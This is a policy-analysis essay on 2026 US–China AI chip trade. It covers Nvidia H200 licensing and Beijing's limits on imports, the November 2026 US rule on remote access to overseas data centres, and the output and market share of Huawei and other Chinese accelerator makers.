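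Reports in March described a fuller approval from Beijing. Nvidia had stopped making the H200 but restarted its supply chain, according to The Decoder's *Beijing approves Nvidia's H200 chip sales*. In May it had still not delivered any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Washington had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but that they had held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Reuters' sources linked the guidance to a change on the American side, but it was not clear what had changed.

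A limited reopening followed in July. The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy some H200s for training. The total might be under 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. Hsiao (2026), in *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies*, called the plan tentative and limited to a few of the largest companies. The general pressure to buy Chinese chips continued. At the end of the month, Liu (2026), in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*, cited market sources who said Beijing was directly pressing the big AI companies to use more local chips.

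Kessler told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Washington had meanwhile licensed a wider group of buyers, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

ByteDance and Tencent finally took deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. American export rules count Hong Kong as part of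 China, so a chip could arrive there under an American licence and still need Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

| Stage | Number of chips | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' orders | More than 2 million | January 2026 | Press reports |
| First Chinese approvals | More than 400,000 | January 2026 | Two unnamed people |
| American licences | Nearly 900,000, including AMD chips | December 2025 to May 2026 | Licensing data from a House committee |
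| Reported Chinese limit | Fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 | Press report |
| Stock in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 | Two unnamed people |
| Deliveries to the mainland | About 10,000 each for several large companies | By November 2026 | One unnamed person |

The licensing figure comes from HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* and is the firmest number in the table. The others are hard to reconcile. Nvidia's revenue from licensed chips in China was $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this covers all Hopper chips, not only the H200. If all of that revenue had come from the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, each would have sold for $4,000. Yet by CNA's prices, an eight-chip server sold for roughly $300,000 in mainland China in late 2025, or about $37,500 per chip including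 the rest of the server. Most of the chips in Hong Kong therefore can't be part of that quarter's sales. Nvidia may still have owned them or planned to record the sales later, or the sources may have overestimated how many there were. Nvidia is unlikely to have sold them earlier, given what Kessler told Congress in July.

Washington allowed far more chips than Beijing let in, and these uncertainties are small compared with that gap. If "several" companies means five or six, they received 50,000 to 60,000 chips through official channels. That is about 6% of what Washington had licensed by May and at most 3% of what Chinese companies had ordered by January. Some more chips came through intermediaries.

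On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The halt may not have made much difference. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said China had already been refusing most deliveries.

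### Why the concession didn't soften Chinese policy

Beijing had softened a little since the autumn of 2025, when regulators barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. Nine months later ByteDance was receiving H200s. But the H200 was better than any chip Beijing had refused in 2025, so officials may have made an exception for a product they could not replace. A more useful comparison is with late 2024, when officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 but tolerated the orders. Two years later Beijing was holding most of the supply of a far better chip at the border, even though Washington was willing to sell it.

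One possible explanation is a ratchet effect, in which each American restriction hardens Chinese policy and later easing doesn't undo the change. A government whose country has been cut off learns that dependence is dangerous, and it doesn't forget this when the supply comes back. This would support the critics of race talk, because a control that Washington imposed for mistaken reasons would keep doing damage after Washington withdrew it.

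A simpler explanation is that Chinese leaders distrusted this particular offer. Washington had stopped and restarted H20 sales within a few months. It offered the H200 under licences that officials could refuse one at a time, with a limit tied to American sales. Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt that the supply would last.

Distrust of Washington alone does not explain why the Chinese state stopped companies' orders for two million H200s, because distrust would be a reason to buy more chips. An H200 already in a Chinese data centre keeps working whatever Washington decides next, so a buyer who fears another ban has good reason to stockpile while sales are allowed. DeepSeek had done this before earlier bans, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025), and the H200 orders would make sense as a larger version of the same thing.

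Chinese chipmakers need customers to improve, as Xi pointed out in 2016, and each imported H200 takes business from them. A government that distrusted Washington and expected another ban might therefore refuse good foreign chips now so that its own industry would be ready later. But a government that wanted a chip industry for its own sake would do the same, so the refusals alone do not show why China's leaders want one.

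Under the reported plan of July 2026, Beijing was prepared to admit the H200 for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, but wanted Chinese chips to have priority for inference, where they were more competitive. Governments that protect a young industry usually keep out foreign goods where local ones are good enough and admit them where local ones are not. A government mainly afraid of a new ban would have worried most about training, where it had no substitute. The plan is therefore some evidence that Beijing was pursuing its old aim of self-reliance, more forcefully now that Chinese chips had improved enough to make it practical.

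Beijing's later actions fit the ratchet better. By November it had let in only a fraction of even the reduced quantity, although companies were short of training chips and no Chinese chip was as good. Protecting an industry is a weak reason to keep out something the industry can't yet make. So the ratchet probably explains part of the result, and the old aim explains at least as much. It would be easier to separate the two if Washington had restored supply when China had made no progress of its own, but that didn't happen with chips.

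Engadget reports that Beijing also worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200, because the chips had to pass through American territory before they reached China. They took this route partly so that Washington could collect its money. If the concern was sincere, this arrangement made the chips harder for Beijing to accept. Beijing might have been more willing to accept chips that came without the detour, but it had also raised security concerns about the H20.

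Bargaining explains some of the shifts in China's chip imports. The first approvals came while Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was visiting China, and the companies' retreat in the spring reportedly followed some American change. But Chinese officials still admitted very few chips after Washington had made a large concession, which suggests that winning concessions was not their main reason for restricting imports.

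PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) suggests that Beijing was balancing its desire for better AI models now against its goal of eventual independence from American hardware. This fits the year quite well, and it helps explain why Beijing repeatedly opened the door to imports only partway, since officials who want both will keep adjusting how many chips they let in.

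### Race talk during the easing

American race talk continued while the controls eased, and officials even used it partly to justify easing them. The January rule refers to "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and to the benefits of American leadership in AI. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler defended the rule, saying that selling the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In September Trump was still writing that whoever won AI would win. Opponents of the sales used the same language. In November the Republican congressman Don Bacon said that Americans could not claim to want to "win the AI race" and then give China their best technology, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang After Trump Pressure Amid China Spy Concerns*.

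Beijing's refusal to relax could therefore reflect American talk, the ratchet or China's old aim of self-reliance. It is mainly evidence against the simplest account of how American talk affects Chinese policy through export controls, in which Beijing hardens when Washington restricts sales and softens when Washington allows them.

So far, there is very little evidence that American words directly affected China's decision on the H200. For the H20, the Financial Times' report about Lutnick's remark was at least some sign that words mattered. For the H200, journalists have reported that Chinese officials worried about dependence on American technology, wanted to support domestic chipmakers and feared tampering. These reported reasons do not include American talk of winning, though officials might not mention it even if it had influenced them.

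It is difficult to treat 2026 as a test of easing, because Washington presented the chip sales as a way to stay ahead. Chinese leaders had already taken offence at the idea that China should remain a customer for second-best chips, so they may not have seen the sales as a concession. A better test would require an American government to sell the chips without describing the sales as a means of winning, which no recent administration has tried.

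### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

While Beijing rationed the H200 at home, Chinese companies were using better chips abroad. They could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysian or Singaporean data centres and train models on them remotely. This was legal because the chips never entered China and a non-Chinese operator usually owned the data centre. IBTimes UK, citing the Financial Times, reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models this way. Such training had grown steadily since Washington stopped H20 sales that April.

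The new rule closed much of this route from 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent. The rule also covers other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The modest deliveries of 10,000 H200s that some Chinese companies received at home were about thirteen times as large.

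Operators cannot easily avoid the limit by splitting work between data centres, because the rule adds together those that share computing resources. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that a foreign data centre also needs permission if it starts to provide the restricted access with chips it already has. Centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Under guidance of 1 December, the deadline is 17 February 2027 and officials will consider each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with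 an exception for American companies.

The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions. The American government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But a Chinese official who took the phrase literally would see a new control and new race talk in the same document, and nobody could then tell which of the two had provoked any response.

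Race framing may have helped cause the rule, but there were other reasons for it. Washington had already banned the physical export of these chips to China, but the ban was weak because companies could rent remote access to them instead. The rule also came days after Huang resigned over an affair with a woman whom American news reports linked to Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the authorities were investigating for diverting chips to China. Lawyers had expected a rule on remote access for some time, so the scandal did not cause it, though it may have affected the timing. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after Trump pressed for it.

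China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not say what they would be.

### First effects on Chinese companies

On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." He had some reason to emphasize the damage, since Tencent's spending plans were about to shrink. But executives usually dislike admitting that a foreign government has held their company back, and other evidence supports him.

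On 2 December Reuters reported that the three largest buyers were changing their budgets for 2027, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to one source. Two sources said it was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. If both statements refer to the same budget, Chinese chipmakers could gain 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) or more from Tencent alone. If Tencent lost all access to Nvidia chips, it would move most of the money.

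Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia chips and related hardware overseas. It is also moving part of its budget, mainly to its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance is likewise shifting money to its own chips and to further purchases from Huawei and Cambricon. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in. Enflame's shares rose 20% after the report, according to Mint.

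Two weeks after the new rule, the companies had only planned these purchases. They had not settled the amounts and were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Chinese chipmakers may also be unable to fill the orders, because their production is limited.

Three of Reuters' sources also expected AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one said Tencent would spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. So the November rule is likely both to reduce total spending and to give Chinese chipmakers a larger share of it. Critics of the controls often emphasize the larger share, while defenders emphasize the lower spending.

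The reported delays at AI developers are harder to explain. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, also from Reuters, attributes the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a more capable one. The rule on data centres had been in force for only a week and can hardly have caused the existing delay, though one source expected it to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

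Moonshot is more exposed, because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. It has released a major model about every six months since July 2025. If it loses all its overseas access, it expects that interval to grow to a year or more, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their chips.

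Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the safeguards against distillation would affect some Chinese developers sooner, since they apply to the later stages of training and the smaller updates between flagship models. The limits on remote access would have a major effect on pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Paul Triolo expected the damage to vary, because Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres while others combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

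### State and company behaviour

The Chinese state and Chinese companies behaved very differently during these twelve months. Companies ordered two million H200s as soon as they could. When Beijing restricted the H200, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia chip that complied with American rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Some buyers paid intermediaries about three times the previous year's price for H200 servers, and others rented computing power abroad. Companies began to move large sums to Chinese chips when Washington threatened those rentals. The state had been pressing them to buy Chinese chips since 2024, including while Washington was offering a better one.

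Commercial demand therefore can't explain the turn away from Nvidia. Chinese companies would not have ordered so many American chips if they had come to prefer domestic ones on their merits. They did hedge, with Alibaba and ByteDance designing their own chips and Huawei already Tencent's largest domestic supplier in 2026. But while Nvidia's chips were available, the companies mostly treated Chinese chips as a supplement to them.

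The critics' warning, as made by Werner and by Rendall and colleagues, concerns what Chinese leaders will decide, and a Tencent budget is not evidence of that. Nor is it hardening in the sense used here, since it involves no new state money or compulsion from Beijing. Tencent lost access to one supplier and looked for another, as it would have done whatever the cause of the loss. The 2027 budgets are therefore not proof that American rhetoric had changed Chinese minds.

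The budgets do matter to the indirect version of the warning. If race framing helped to produce the November rule, it also helped to send billions of yuan to Chinese chipmakers. Beijing had spent two years pushing companies to buy from them, with limited success, and the American rule may achieve this within months. The effect depends only on companies needing chips, whether or not any Chinese leader believes in a race, which makes it the best-supported part of the argument about 2026. The role of race framing in the rule itself remains uncertain.

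As in the H20 dispute, the state's behaviour gives the strong version of the warning little support. Several hundred thousand of the best training chips available to China were sitting in Hong Kong while Chinese developers ran short. The strong version could still be right if Beijing expects a long contest and is accepting a slower start in exchange for a supply that nobody can cut off. But that kind of race looks very like the self-reliance policy China had before.

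Refusing the H200, however, hurt China less while its companies could rent Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Beijing could protect its chipmakers at home and still benefit from American hardware abroad. With the overseas route closing, the same refusal will hurt much more, and the stock in Hong Kong is the quickest replacement available. If Beijing now lets most of those chips in, its leaders care more about the pace of AI than their conduct up to November suggested. If it leaves them in storage while Tencent cuts its plans and Moonshot delays its models, it will have sacrificed much more AI progress for chip self-reliance than it did by refusing the H20.

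## Huawei and other Chinese AI chips

Beijing was able to reject Nvidia's chips because Chinese companies were already making AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. In the first half of 2026, these companies supplied about half of the accelerators shipped in China, and Huawei alone supplied more than a quarter. Critics of the American export controls say the controls created these competitors, while defenders say the controls have kept them small. The warning about race talk depends less on that dispute than on whether Chinese chipmakers are trying harder than they otherwise would.

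### Chip designers before October 2022

Huawei announced its first two Ascend accelerators in October 2018. It began selling the more powerful one, the Ascend 910, in August 2019, three months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. According to *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, made the 910. Huawei lost TSMC as its manufacturer when Washington extended its export rules in 2020.

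Most of Huawei's Chinese competitors are nearly as old. The shipment figures in the table come from the research firm IDC, as reported by Reuters in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026). The figures for the smaller companies are calculated from rounded market shares.

| Company | Before October 2022 | Accelerators shipped, first half of 2026 |
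|---|---|---|
| Huawei | First Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | First AI chip in 2019 | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | Began in 2016; joined the Shanghai stock market in 2020 | About 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | First chip in 2018 | About 80,000 |
| Hygon | Accelerators on sale by 2021 | About 60,000 |
| Enflame | Began in 2018; first training chip in 2019 | |
| Biren | Began in 2019; first chip in August 2022 | |
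| Moore Threads and MetaX | Both began in 2020 | |

None of these companies started because of the October 2022 rule. American and British investors were backing similar start-ups, such as Cerebras and Graphcore, in those years, so the Chinese founders did not need a political reason to start theirs. But Moore Threads and MetaX began after the American actions against ZTE and Huawei, when their founders could see that Chinese customers might later need a domestic supplier.

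The rule didn't bring the Chinese designers quick success either. Washington put Cambricon on the Entity List in December 2022, and Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023, which made it hard for them to use TSMC. Cambricon's revenue was only about 0.7 billion yuan in both 2022 and 2023. It reached 6.5 billion in 2025. That year Chinese companies were spending heavily on AI, Washington stopped H20 sales for three months, and Chinese officials pressed companies to buy at home. Because these happened together, nobody can say how much of the growth came from the controls.

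### Huawei's Ascend chips

By 2024 Huawei was selling the Ascend 910B. According to Silicon UK's *Huawei Claims AI Chip Equals Nvidia*, a Huawei executive said the chip reached 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in some tests of training language models and beat it by 20% in others. The A100 was then four years old. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, puts two dies (pieces of processor silicon) in one package. McGuire (2025) reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers concluded the 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100.

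Many of those dies came from Taiwan. Huawei used shell companies to order them from TSMC, which stopped production when it discovered the fraud. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* puts the number at 2 million, and McGuire says nearly 3 million over 2023 and 2024. Two million would be enough for a million 910Cs. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, so the TSMC dies could have supplied nearly all of them, depending on how many were faulty or already used. A teardown of a 910C also found memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The Chinese chips that officials were urging companies to buy in 2025 were therefore partly foreign.

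Huawei now depends much more on SMIC. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 in the 910C. A large die is more likely to contain a defect, so a factory with an immature process wastes less silicon by making small ones. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller. When Huawei published its plans, McGuire noted that the 950 would have less processing power than the chip it replaced, and suggested that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in quantity.

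Huawei released those plans on 18 September 2025, a day after the Financial Times reported that regulators had told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025) gives the original dates, and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) gives the specifications. A year later, Huawei brought one chip's release forward and added another chip, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, measured here at the low precision that AI models can tolerate.

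| Chip | Date in the 2025 plan | Date in the 2026 plan | Petaflops | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | In production | 1 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | | 1 | 4 |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | Early 2027 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | 4 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | | 2029 | | |

The faster schedule is less impressive than it looks. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei split the 960 into two chips and that only the training version is arriving three quarters early. It also reports that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

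According to Epoch AI, the 950DT does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and has similar memory bandwidth. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, cites analysts who consider the 950 series roughly comparable "by some measures" to the stronger H200. The analysts may have meant memory bandwidth, which often matters more than calculation speed when a company runs a trained model. Huawei also connects many weak chips into one large system. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 such systems built with 910Cs. The best-known type contains 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent.

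Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Huawei's 970 chip is supposed to be four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process will pack only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the improvement will have to come from larger dies or more dies per package, and both raise the risk of faults.

### Sales and shortages

Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei based this forecast on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Demand rose after DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, with software adapted to Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek had given Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to the model.

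Cambricon's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 9.53 billion yuan, about double the year before, according to ITHome's *寒武纪 2026 年第三季度归母净利润 14.04 亿元，同比增长 147.74%* (2026). But third-quarter revenue was 3.53 billion yuan, far below the 6.26 billion analysts had expected. Bloomberg attributed the gap to limited manufacturing capacity and a shortage of memory chips. Cambricon had aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. At its first-half pace, it would deliver about 200,000.

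The companies that went public in the winter of 2025 to 2026 are growing faster from a lower base. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) reports that Moore Threads' third-quarter revenue rose 1,774% to 1.55 billion yuan, which implies revenue of about 83 million in the same quarter of 2025. MetaX's revenue rose 367% to 1.5 billion. Revenue at Hygon, which also makes ordinary processors, rose 45% to 5.9 billion, according to City News Service's *Hygon Posts 38% Surge in Q3 Profit on Domestic Chip Demand*. Hygon spent so much on inventory to secure its supply that its operations used 2.4 billion yuan of cash in nine months.

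According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, T-Head mostly serves its owner, Alibaba, and has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 units of the Zhenwu 810E, which T-Head compares to the H20. The paper also counts at least nine Chinese makers with more than 10,000 shipments or orders. Enflame is smaller than T-Head and depends on Tencent.

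### Estimates of the domestic share

The domestic share is the percentage of AI accelerators bought in China that Chinese companies supply. CSIS cites a TrendForce forecast that it would reach 50% in 2026. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 is consistent with this, since the five Chinese companies with published shares supplied 47% in total and smaller ones must have supplied some of the rest. Morgan Stanley expects the domestic share to reach 86% by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

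Estimates of Nvidia's share differ much more. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said it had fallen from 95% to zero, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's China market share fallen to zero*. The research firm Bernstein put it at about 40% for 2025 and forecast 8% for 2026. IDC put it at 55% for 2025, according to Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* (2026), and at 34% for the first half of 2026. In September 2026 Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though IDC still had Nvidia ahead in June.

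Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI chip sale. Huang was describing the data-centre chips that Nvidia could legally sell, and he was arguing for permission to sell more. IDC counts units, so a weak chip counts as much as a strong one, whereas revenue estimates give more weight to expensive chips. IDC didn't say which Nvidia products it included or whether it counted smuggled ones. The 678,000 Nvidia chips it counted can't have been mainly H200s, since very few of those had arrived by July.

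Even an accurate domestic share can be misleading about how much computing power a country has. Suppose China imports 80 accelerators in one year and makes 20, for a domestic share of 20%. If imports fall to 30 the next year and domestic production rises to 30, the share climbs to 50%, but the country gets 60 new chips instead of 100.

The real figures are better for China than these invented ones. IDC gives the 2026 figures and the growth rates, which are enough to calculate the figures for 2025.

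| Accelerators shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 1.21 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | More than 300,000 | 572,000 |
| All others | Up to 390,000 | 758,000 |
| Total | About 1.90 million | 2.008 million |

Nvidia's sales fell by half a million chips, but Chinese suppliers and the smaller foreign ones slightly more than made up for this, and total supply rose by about 5%. Computing power may have risen by more, because many of the chips Nvidia sold in early 2025 were H20s, which have less than a sixth of the processing power of an H200 and about a third of that of an Ascend 950. But if many of the Nvidia chips were smuggled high-end models, China would have lost a great deal of computing power with them.

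A 5% increase is still very small for this industry. According to a report cited by Global Times, the world market for AI chips grew by more than 80% in value over the same period. China accounted for 20 to 30% of demand and only 6% of supply. For the whole of 2026, IDC expects Chinese shipments to grow by 19%, while TrendForce expects shipments of high-end chips to grow by 83%, to 5 million, so the two firms must be counting different things.

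### Factories and memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, which is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. By May 2026, Washington had licensed nearly 900,000 American chips for sale to China, many of them H200s, which do about as many calculations as an H100. Beijing kept most of them out, giving up roughly as much computing power as Huawei will produce in a year.

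The tightest limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed next to the processor to supply it with data quickly. South Korean companies dominate the market, and Washington restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. As early as September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis identified HBM as the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They thought Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million dies that year but enough memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

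That forecast was too low, apparently because Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled more memory than outsiders realized. In 2026 Huawei is also avoiding the memory shortage with the 950PR, which makes up half of its estimated output, or 750,000 chips. The 950PR probably uses slower, cheaper memory that the Chinese company CXMT can make in quantity. Huawei sells it for the first stage of answering a query, when the chip needs less memory bandwidth. Another 430,000 chips are older 910Cs with foreign memory, mostly from the stockpile, and 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 have Chinese HBM. By this estimate, a third of Huawei's chips still depend on foreign memory, and the stockpile will run out in 2026.

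Manufacturing capacity is the other limit. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* (2025) reports SemiAnalysis' forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 by 2027. Part of that capacity would be enough to make millions of Ascend chips a year. But SMIC gets fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does, and Huawei is only one of its customers. Cambricon's results suggest that smaller designers have more trouble getting factory capacity.

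The American rules also stop Chinese designers from using TSMC for advanced AI chips, and this may do the most lasting damage. TSMC made the Ascend 910 on a 7-nanometre process in 2019. Seven years later, SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on a process of the same class. That process has about half the transistor density of the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

### Did the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

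In June 2026 Xu thanked the United States for its pressure. "If the United States hadn't forced our country, our companies, and our industry", he said, Huawei would not have developed LogicFolding, its method of stacking layers of processor circuits. He added that the pressure had let China's chip industry truly grow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*. TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government* reports that he admitted in the same interview that Huawei's chipmaking was some years behind. The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding isn't due until 2030. Xu has every reason to tell Americans that their policy has failed, because Huawei gains more than any other company from Nvidia's absence.

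Huang makes a similar argument. He said that the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster, and the state newspaper China Daily published his remarks. His company wants to sell in China, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Brookings, which does not sell chips, reaches the same conclusion in *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025).

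In *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, Paul Triolo accepts export controls as an important tool but wants clearer definitions and thresholds that suit the industry. His position is milder than critics of the controls sometimes suggest. He advises companies that do business in China, which may make him more alert to the costs of the controls.

CSIS has the best explanation of how controls could help Chinese chipmakers. YMTC began looking for Chinese suppliers in 2019 because it feared being cut off. CSIS argues that this fear spread to companies that buy AI chips, and that their orders paid for the next generation of Chinese products. One of the paper's three authors is a trade lawyer for the chip industry, which loses sales under the controls, but the buyers' behaviour in 2026 supports the argument.

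McGuire makes the fullest case on the other side. He worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, so he is defending a policy of the administration he served in. His estimate of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia has held up well, although Huawei made far more chips than most people expected. In December 2025 he tested what he called very aggressive assumptions, including 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks that number was right. Even on those assumptions, he calculated that Huawei's computing output would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026, which is close to the current estimate.

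McGuire was less successful at explaining Beijing's decisions. He thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, because China was so short of computing power. China then got an offer of better chips but kept most of them out.

Other defenders say the controls delay China. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, told The Cipher Brief that it was unrealistic to think China would have stayed dependent on Western technology. James Sanders of CNAS expects China to eventually build its own AI chip industry, and wants stricter controls on chipmaking tools to slow that down.

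The two sides are partly measuring different things. Miller (2025), in *How US Export Controls Have and Haven't Curbed Chinese AI*, proposes judging the controls by China's chipmaking ability, the quality of its AI models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. A policy could easily do well on one measure and badly on another. The American rules removed Nvidia, Huawei's strongest competitor, which left Huawei with more customers than it can serve. They also cut Huawei off from its best suppliers, TSMC and Korean memory makers, so its chips are worse and it has fewer of them to sell.

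US export controls have probably increased Chinese chipmakers' revenue and reduced the quality and number of accelerators available in China. Beijing is partly responsible for both effects, since it limited Nvidia's sales throughout 2026 while Washington was issuing licences.

### Effort without success

The warning is that race talk will make China try harder, whether or not it succeeds. If American policy led Beijing to spend hundreds of billions of yuan on chips that never matched Nvidia's, China's policy would still have hardened. McGuire's figures therefore do not count against the warning. Huawei's growing market share does little to confirm it, because sales can rise when customers have no other supplier.

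Spending and expansion plans are direct evidence of effort. Cambricon's research spending rose 74% in the third quarter of 2026 and Hygon's rose 49%. Huawei is adding two chip factories of its own, and SMIC aims to increase its most advanced capacity fivefold within two years. A Shanghai state investment company has backed Biren. Any company with full order books would do most of this, though Chinese officials helped fill those books by keeping Nvidia out. The clearest sign of state effort is still that the government compels buyers to choose Chinese chips.

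*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argues that Xi's push for self-reliance predates the chip controls and so is not a response to them. The dates of the first Ascend chips support that chronology, but the controls could still have made an existing aim more urgent. Xu's remarks are more useful on this point than on whether the controls failed. He may exaggerate what Huawei has achieved, but he is well placed to know why it changed its methods. He attributed the change to American pressure on the company and its industry, and did not mention American talk of winning at AI.

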